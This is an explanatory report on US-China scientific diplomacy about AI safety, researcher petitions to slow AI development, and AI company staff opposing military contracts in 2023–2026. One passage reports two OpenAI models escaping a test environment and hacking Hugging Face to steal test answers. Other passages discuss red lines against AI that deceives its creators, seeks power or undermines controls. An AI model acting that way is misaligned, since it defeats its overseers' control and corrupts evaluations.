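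Describing AI development as a national race can drive researchers away even when nobody accuses them of anything. In 2025 the physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and said Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40% of the decision. The move did not slow the American effort, but a company known for its warnings about AI lost a researcher with ties to both countries.

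Others have gone back to China. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead a generously funded AI institute in Beijing. The Australian Institute of International Affairs attributes the move partly to that funding and partly to the suspicion Zhu faced in the United States. Researchers who return bring American friendships as well as skills. But those who return now and join a leading private AI company may need official approval to visit their former colleagues in the United States.

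## Joint statements and calls to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

Travel controls and investigations have made it harder for American and Chinese AI researchers to meet, but senior scientists from both countries have kept signing joint statements. Since 2023 they have agreed on some things no AI system should be able to do and on the safety problems that most need research. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of mostly American companies went further and asked for the means to slow AI development deliberately. They addressed only the US government, and no employees of Chinese companies are known to have signed.

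### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023 four computer scientists brought colleagues together at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track 2 meetings. The four were Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, takes no money from AI companies.

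Nineteen people, four of them based in mainland China, signed the statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre, CHAI. The signatories thought AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register the most capable models, and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also proposed requiring developers to immediately shut down every copy of an AI system that crossed any of a set of red lines. The English text says developers "should" satisfy regulators that a system will not cross a red line, while the slightly stricter Chinese text makes this a condition of approval.

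The second statement specified the red lines, which the first had not done. It came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, held with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the organisers described the officials as enthusiastic.

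The group turned to enforcement in Venice that September. Under the statement quoted by Gardels, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines, and countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards. The signatories included people at leading American and Chinese companies, among them Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, but neither of those companies had accepted the text itself.

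A fourth statement followed in Shanghai in July 2025. Participants included Yao, Russell, the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They called for red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate verification.

A year later, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Beijing signatories had wanted to make such behavior impossible. OpenAI deactivated one of the models, an unreleased research system, but it had already released the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. No international body had the power to order a shutdown.

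There is also no public sign that signing changed what Zhipu built. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan analysis that placed the company's summer 2026 model close to the American frontier. Zhipu now calls itself Z.ai. Another appeal urged governments to agree on verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December.

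### Shared research and the Chinese association

Scientists can agree on research priorities more easily than on prohibitions. In 2025 Singapore hosted a conference at which more than 100 experts from 11 countries set priorities for safety research, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The resulting Singapore Consensus covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

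*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) updates an earlier version and adds a fourth area, preparing society for accidents and misuse. It also gives priority to tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and to ways of checking oversight that companies have delegated to AI. Contributors included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all in a personal capacity.

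The document does not commit anyone to building less. Casper and Mindermann argue that sharing much of this research benefits everyone at "little to no competitive cost", which helps explain why so many rivals took part. Their participation is therefore weak evidence that they would keep a promise that put them at a competitive disadvantage. But the work brings together people who could later help draft such a promise. Dawn Song and Summer Yue of Meta, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind and Matthew Jagielski of Anthropic contributed, and all four signed the American petition that July.

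China's main institution for such exchanges is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other governments. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it for the Carnegie Endowment in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. They found that it was a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and research groups under the industry ministry. It mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Some members test models for dangerous abilities, but the association showed few signs of doing so itself.

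The association's leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet. All three have signed statements from the International Dialogues. Singer and colleagues trace the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Being invited to international meetings and signing joint statements helped these scientists present AI safety in China as a respectable subject for policy.

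This is good evidence that contact with foreigners helped create an association inside a rival state, but the association has not restrained anyone. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government supported it mostly because China wanted a place in global discussions, while economic growth remained its immediate priority. As of mid-2025, the association's international work had not led to strict safety testing of Chinese frontier models.

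### What rivals can safely share

Safety research can also help a rival. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues warn that working on safety with a rival country may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give one side a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a back door in software that both will use.

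Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of research and judged verification and shared protocols particularly suitable for cooperation. Verification covers ways to check claims about AI systems or compliance with an agreement, and shared protocols are agreed procedures for safety work. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon are riskier to share, because designing them may require secret knowledge about the weapons. The researchers present these as relative judgements and did not try to measure which area would bring the greatest benefits.

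Their conclusion fits the game theory, in which proof that a rival is keeping an agreement helps more than a comparison of progress. Verification would also give scientists better evidence than personal assurances to take back to their own countries.

American and Chinese researchers already have some experience working together on AI safety. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country. Britain previously ranked first. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

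### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 employees of several frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They argued that society might then need more time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

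The signatories wanted governments to prepare a way of slowing AI development in case it became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet or promise to refuse any work. In the terms used earlier, this was persuasion, directed at one government. Several signatories explained that companies could not simply arrange a slowdown themselves, because such an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law.

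In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator thezvi reproduced Andrew Trask's early count, which compared the number of signatories with each company's staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

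These shares are rough because the staff figures include salespeople and recruiters, so they don't show what share of researchers signed, and because some of the Google signatories worked outside DeepMind. The total reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The signatories were unusually senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's head of pretraining, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Their endorsements gave it more weight in Washington, but also meant that most signatories were not defying their employers. Even so, nearly a quarter of those on an early list withheld their names.

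The list of signatories, as akrolsmir (2026) copied it in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication, has 1,134 entries and includes no Chinese employer. It gives companies but not locations, so some signatories could work in China for foreign companies. Many may have studied in China, as many leading researchers at American institutions did. But an engineer at DeepSeek who signed would have been petitioning a foreign government that accuses Chinese companies of stealing American technology.

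Seventy signatories added public comments, and they disagreed about China. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in both countries saw that the other side also wanted to slow down, which is the reasoning of an assurance game. Michael Thiessen, also of Google, wanted to work with China because it had shown interest in cooperating on safety. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily but feared that an arms race with China would lead to terrible risks. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow while competitors advanced. Klingner and Moore could sign the same statement because it did not specify what Americans should do if China refused.

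The statement was also vague in other ways. Lauren Deason of Meta supported it but wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant. Nate Soares of the campaign group MIRI was glad the statement existed but thought it far too weak. He objected to phrases such as "may need" and to the suggestion that better security and oversight could contain machines that improve themselves. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. The policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out that the statement did not specify any intervention or offer evidence that would convince lawmakers.

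thezvi agreed with much of Soares's criticism but defended the compromise, arguing that the word "stop" would have cost many signatures. The socialists at Stuttgart had made a similar bargain in 1907. Vague wording carries less risk in a request to begin preparations than in a promise to act during a crisis. Still, nobody can infer from the 1,324 signatures how many people would support an actual slowdown, let alone refuse to work if Washington rejected one.

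### Amodei's proposals and the replies

Amodei went further in his 12 September essay, which urged companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views. But in the essay Amodei also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's output. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger for the US and the world", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The next day he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

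These warnings about China may have made the proposal easier for American officials to accept, but they made it harder for many Chinese commentators to accept. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the state-run Global Times that countries and companies that find it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a cover for business interests. The article also quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who said fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI. None of these people is an AI researcher, and a state newspaper selects its experts, so the article is better evidence of an official line than of what engineers think.

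The suspicion has a reasonable basis. If both countries slowed by the same amount, the United States would keep its lead, and export controls might widen it. A Chinese researcher who shares Amodei's fear of uncontrolled AI could still reject such a slowdown. A mutual slowdown would be easier to accept if it did not commit China to staying behind.

On 30 November Amodei and Altman each published another essay. Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, while it improved security, cleaned up training data and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman wrote that OpenAI had also slowed its work "at a real competitive cost". Faisal (2026) reports on both essays in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. If these accounts are accurate, this was restraint in the strict sense, because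 the companies built their models more slowly. The slowdown was also brief, and nobody outside the companies could easily check it. Anthropic's stated reasons were internal problems, not an understanding with researchers in China.

Amodei also proposed American legislation that would require frontier companies to assess risks, accept outside testing, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model. The government could also block dangerous training. He still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

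This charge has some merit. Large companies can afford extensive testing more easily than start-ups can, and strict rules on openly released models would help Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to closed ones. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made a related argument at the UN Security Council in September. When his staff tried to defend themselves against OpenAI's models, safeguards in closed American models blocked their requests, so they used an open Chinese model. He worried more about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about powerful AI itself.

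But a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. Amodei's plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training, so it would be a strange request if its only aim were to hurt competitors. Sacks's charge is a good reason to have independent officials write the tests and to exempt small developers, but it does not rebut the warning about losing control.

The companies also struggled to coordinate. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly disagreed with the calls for a slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist and dozens of other employees had signed the July statement.

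Two senior Chinese scientists responded to the November essays at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who runs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount." Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, did not want a few company chiefs to set the pace. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, in which companies keep innovating under strict safety rules. Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed its limits.

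Gao is less opposed to restraint than the slogan suggests. He accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own objectives, a position close to the Beijing red line against systems that improve themselves. Scientists in both countries might therefore agree to ban certain kinds of AI even if they cannot agree to slow AI in general. However, someone would first have to define those systems precisely enough for both countries to recognise one.

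### What reached governments

The American and Chinese governments had discussed AI before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, so the paper could not have prompted their first talks. Presidents Biden and Xi put AI on their summit agenda in 2023, and officials held a dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks later lapsed, then resumed in 2026.

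| 2026 | Researchers and companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| May | Second Singapore conference | Trump and Xi discuss official AI talks in Beijing |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* | |
| Early September | Brookings and Fudan scholars publish proposals, including a hotline | |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown | |
| 20 September | | Washington announces a dialogue with China and proposes incident alerts |
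| 23 September | Amodei and Altman address the UN Security Council | |
| 24 September | | Trump and Xi meet in Washington |
| November | Amodei and Altman publish new essays (30 November) | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

*Pacing the Frontier* cannot have started the talks, because the two leaders had discussed them in May. At most, it made them more urgent or helped shape their content. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials also saw the talks as a way for Washington to gain valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. The Hugging Face attack in July also gave both governments a reason to worry, regardless of what researchers asked for.

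The September result was modest. After meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had established an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Three days later, Amodei asked the Security Council for a global alert system, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). His speech came too late to have prompted the similar US proposal. He could have suggested the idea privately beforehand, but there is no public evidence that he did.

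Amodei also wanted more than alerts. He proposed that countries start with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to verify that others were keeping them. The July signatories had asked for tools to control the pace of development, but an alert system would only notify a government that something had gone wrong, without slowing development.

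The incident channel is more plausibly linked to Track 2 experts. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security. In early September two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals for both governments. Jiang wanted a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side could explain that an unusual operation was an accident before the other treated it as an attack. Both participants wanted to protect nuclear command systems from autonomous AI attacks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the dialogue's work "helps inform official discussions".

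About two weeks later Washington proposed something similar. Participants in such a dialogue could have passed the idea on privately long before they published it. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), a participant with seven years' experience of Track 2 talks on AI and national security was already discussing the prospects for renewed official talks that summer. So there is a known channel between these experts and officials, and the proposals are similar. But no public document shows an official taking the idea from the dialogue, and neither government has endorsed the experts' proposals. Hotlines are a familiar tool between nuclear powers, so American officials could easily have thought of one themselves. The Track 2 experts probably helped make a hotline seem normal and useful, but the evidence does not show that they caused Washington's proposal.

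Chinese scientists had more direct access to their leaders. Participants in the Dialogues presented their statements to senior officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and some already advised the leadership. Singer and colleagues thought a 2025 speech by Xi suggested that the association's members might be influencing China's leaders. Xi's warning in July 2026 about loss of control also suggests this. He had agreed to the principle of human control for nuclear weapons in 2024, and he called for human control of AI that July. His statement at the White House in September that AI should always be "under human control" was therefore not a sign of Bengio's influence, although Bengio had told the Security Council much the same the day before. Chinese scientists have probably affected how their leaders talk about AI, but there is no sign yet that they have slowed its development.

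Trump was less receptive in public. On the morning of the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, expected the two leaders to resume the discussion in Shenzhen in November. After that meeting Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

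Even a working alert system might fail in a crisis. Chinese officials did not answer American calls in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the Brookings dialogue, argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other to set up such a system, because they have the same vulnerabilities. Named contacts and agreed categories of incident could help each side work out what the other intended. Lim and Kok also quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who expects the competition to continue much as before and notes that the companies building the models have no part in the proposed system.

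## AI company staff against military contracts

In March 2018 it became public that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter in April opposing the work, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI Principles, in which it promised not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violated international norms. That October, as Belfield records, it dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

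The Pentagon carried on without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had always sold to the military and intelligence agencies, took over much of the work in 2019. Google's contract had started at about \$9 million, and by 2025 the Pentagon was prepared to spend up to \$1.3 billion on Palantir's version. The protest restrained Google but not the country, because the state found someone else to do the work, as it did when physicists refused to work on weapons.

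Google's restraint did not last either. Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* describes how the company steadily rebuilt its military business, and in December 2022 it won a share of a cloud contract worth up to \$9 billion. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the promise about weapons and surveillance that staff had won seven years earlier. Two executives announced the change, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in 2018 had signed a pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. They justified the change by writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

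### Anthropic's refusal and the letter of solidarity

The next big dispute began with a company, Anthropic, rather than its staff. Anthropic had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to \$200 million. But it ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that select and kill targets without human oversight. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Dario Amodei refused.

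On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon also ordered the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Fortune (2026). Congress had created supply-chain risk powers mainly to keep out suppliers that a foreign adversary might control, and the Pentagon had never publicly used them against an American company.

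Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had issued them under two laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A company can therefore lose government customers even after a court rules that the government violated its free speech rights.

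Staff at Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's competitors, had started organising before Hegseth acted. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked their leaders to keep refusing the two uses that Anthropic had refused. The Decoder reported an early count of about 175 signatories at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI. By 28 February there were 573 and 93, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and the total later approached a thousand. More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.

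The signatories accused the Pentagon of making each company afraid that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. This is the reasoning of an assurance game, in which each side is willing to refuse if it expects the other to refuse too, so a public list of names can make refusal safer.

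It did not work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February, while people were still signing. A few days later, after complaints from users and staff, it added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting. By early May seven AI companies had agreements with the Pentagon, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026), and Anthropic was not one of them. Perhaps the effort failed because the companies were not in an assurance game, since Anthropic's exclusion was a business opportunity for its competitors.

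### Resignations at Google DeepMind

Before Google signed, more than 560 of its staff, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, had urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. According to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, they pointed out that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so employees might never learn that the military was using their models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

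More than 600 people eventually signed, roughly 0.3% of the about 190,000 people Google's parent company now employs. In 2018 the share was roughly 3.5% of about 85,000 employees. Staff had also become more afraid of protesting. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the safety researcher Alex Turner describes lobbying Dean over lunch, messaging the chief executive, and drafting contractual limits that experts in military and surveillance law had reviewed. According to Turner, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, nobody evaluated the proposal, and the company then signed quietly. Turner also rejected the argument that Google had to accept the Pentagon's terms to beat China, arguing that it could work with democratic governments without agreeing to everything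 one administration demanded.

Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director also resigned over the contract in June, a decision that had become "unavoidable". Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, left DeepMind in October. He told the BBC, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and little ability to see how it was used.

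Sofia Liguori's resignation was the one that changed something. She was a research engineer in London who had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October and published her reasons and her contract, even though the contract forbade her from ever disparaging the company.

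*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff over these terms. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. This was a real concession, because researchers who cannot speak after resigning can only withhold their labour. The concession did not affect the Pentagon contract.

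### The union drive

DeepMind's London staff are also trying to form a union, which would give them more leverage than resigning individually. In the spring of 2026, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) held a vote in which 98% backed a bid for recognition. Only union members took part, though some headlines reported it as a vote by DeepMind's staff to unionise. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) lists among the demands an independent body to oversee ethics and a right for employees to refuse projects on moral grounds. Organisers also want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries.

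In May DeepMind declined to voluntarily recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, but agreed to talks through a public mediation service, as Alliance News reported in *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). In November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a British employer to recognise a union. By then a new law had given unions a right of access to workplaces, and Google had agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

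On 1 December the staff had still not voted. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that a ballot of about 1,200 people was coming soon and that a simple majority of those voting would decide it. The organisers hoped more than half of the office would take part. They have kept their names out of the press, partly to imitate a Serbian student movement that had no public leaders.

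Winning the ballot would not give DeepMind staff a say over military contracts. Under British law, a union that wins recognition this way can require the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind's managers argue that the union's role ends there, and they have a good legal case. The company could agree to discuss other subjects, but nobody could force it to.

Strikes may also lack legal protection. British law protects strikers when the dispute concerns their own employment, including how their employer allocates work. A demand for the right to refuse work on moral grounds could probably qualify. But a strike to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract would look more like a political strike, which the law doesn't protect.

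### Where leverage comes from

DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace. The staff Steinhorn interviewed said that managers worried a lot about people leaving and that the company had not laid anyone off in years. They also thought the technology changed so quickly that a new recruit might spend months learning models that were already obsolete. Liguori argued that no company could withstand a strike because products like Gemini and Claude need constant maintenance. However, a current employee told the BBC that plenty of early-career people were ready to replace those who left. If objectors leave and people with fewer objections replace them, the company becomes easier to manage.

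The risk of losing shares or a visa makes staff less willing to use their leverage. A foreigner on an American H-1B visa who leaves a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, and a British work visa also depends on a sponsor. A right to refuse one project while keeping the job avoids both problems, which helps explain why the DeepMind organisers want it. Few people in the industry have a union to negotiate that right for them. In the United States, 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of workers overall.

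Even if staff persuade their company to refuse a military contract, a competitor can accept it, and the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier. If Anthropic and the seven companies that signed had each had an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.5^8, or 1 in 256. A letter signed by staff across companies could improve those odds by making one refusal encourage another, but "We Will Not Be Divided" covered only two of the companies. Staff at Palantir were unlikely to sign because they had chosen to join a defence contractor.

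The state can also penalise or compel a company that refuses. It can exclude the company from federal business, as it did with Anthropic. The letter's signatories claimed that officials had also considered invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to prioritise national defence work. The two threats seem inconsistent, since exclusion implies that Anthropic's models are dangerous and compulsion implies that they are indispensable. But either could persuade a board of directors that its employees are asking for too much.

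Anthropic survived the punishment and still builds some of the world's most capable models, so refusal doesn't always ruin a company. It helped that most of its customers were in the private sector. A smaller company that depended on government contracts might have had to give way. Anthropic's executives were the ones who refused, so its staff didn't have to defy their employer.

Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that governments have an incentive to rely on technology companies rather than constrain them, so pressure from workers is needed alongside regulation. Reis also cites evidence that staff had been resisting military work less in recent years. Protest revived in 2026. But the same incentive gives governments a reason to side with executives against staff when a company is useful to national power, and in 2026 the executives of most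 companies wanted the contracts anyway.

### Whether automation weakens staff

Coding agents might give AI staff less leverage from withholding their labor. According to Belfield, companies in 2020 could not run with a skeleton crew. Now, a few managers and many agents could keep existing products running for some time during a strike, and perhaps continue to improve them.

There is some evidence for this in the labour market. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers had fared much better. AI may not explain all of the fall, because interest rates and other things also changed in those years. In July 2026 more than 4,500 Google staff demanded protection from layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*.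 That is about seven times as many as signed the April letter on classified work.

However, the fall in jobs for young developers suggests that AI replaces beginners before experts. When Anthropic surveyed its own engineers in August 2025, they used Claude for about 60% of their work, but most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of it. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that share is probably higher now. But losing a person who directs fifty agents is more disruptive than losing one who writes code alone, because much more work stops. DeepMind's concern about attrition in late 2026 also suggests that it didn't think it could already replace its researchers.

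Automation therefore seems to be concentrating leverage in fewer people. A small group can agree more quickly, but its members tend to be the best paid, the most senior and the closest to management. Automation also threatens the ordinary engineers who sign petitions and vote in ballots. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted a union now, before companies could claim that software had made researchers replaceable too. If companies automate most AI research, as OpenAI intends, this kind of refusal will lose much of its force.

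### 996.ICU and the rival border

None of the protests so far involved staff on the rival side. "We Will Not Be Divided" was a letter from employees to leaders at American companies. One of its two demands, against domestic mass surveillance, would have protected people in the United States but not in China. The other, on autonomous weapons, would have benefited foreigners too, but the signatories did not ask Chinese engineers to make the same demand of their companies.

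Google staff have also objected to working for the Chinese state. In August 2018, two months after the company gave up Maven, they learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and published another open letter. Google later abandoned the project, but critics still saw a double standard. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google had opened an AI research centre in Beijing in 2017, and the refusal of Google staff to work on Maven made the centre harder to defend in Washington.

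The best example of solidarity between technology workers in the two countries was about working hours. In March 2019 anonymous Chinese programmers created a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, an American website where programmers share code. The name referred to working from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week, and ending up in intensive care. The programmers listed companies that demanded such hours and circulated a software licence that barred employers who broke labour law from using code released under it. Within weeks, more than 200,000 GitHub users had marked the page as a favourite. Several Chinese companies' browsers, including Tencent's and Alibaba's, then blocked it.

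Microsoft had bought GitHub the year before and had a large business in China, so the protesters had reason to fear it would take the page down. In April a group of Microsoft and GitHub employees published a letter of support, asking the company to keep the page available to everyone. They argued that multinational companies would otherwise play workers in different countries off against one another. The page stayed up, though Microsoft might have kept it up without the letter, since removing it would have caused a scandal among programmers everywhere.

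This was practical cross-border solidarity. The Chinese protesters needed access to a website outside Chinese control, and the Americans asked their own employer not to take it away. But the Americans risked little, and the protesters were not opposing their government. The 72-hour working week broke Chinese labour law, and state newspapers criticised it too. In August 2021 China's supreme court and labour ministry declared the practice illegal, though many companies continued it informally. The protest had helped make the issue public, but the government acted when it suited its campaign against the technology companies.

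Long hours might still be a better issue than weapons for starting contact between AI staff in the two countries. By 2025 some American AI start-ups were also openly asking for 996 schedules, and staff in both countries could say the race was exhausting them. An agreement to work fewer hours would also slow AI development slightly. But nobody has tried to organise one, and employers could offset it by hiring more people or running more agents.

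A Chinese engineer who opposed military AI would be in far more danger than the 996 protesters were. China allows only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls, and workers have no protected right to strike. Police often charge organisers with "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which can bring five years in prison. In 2018 they detained workers who had tried to form their own union at Jasic Technology, a welding equipment maker in Shenzhen, along with students who supported them. GitHub offers limited protection. In 2021 a Beijing court sentenced Chen Mei and Cai Wei to 15 months for using it to archive articles that the censors had removed.

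Chinese AI staff have further reasons to be careful. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and publishing details of a military project could count as revealing state secrets. The reported travel controls would also make it hard for many senior researchers to leave. Someone in Hangzhou who did what Liguori did could go to prison, not just face a lawsuit. Given these risks, it is unsurprising that there is no known public protest against military work by a Chinese AI company's staff. Their silence doesn't show that they approve of the work. Some may quietly avoid it, but foreigners cannot see or count these refusals, so an American who wants proof of Chinese restraint before refusing military work will not get it this way.

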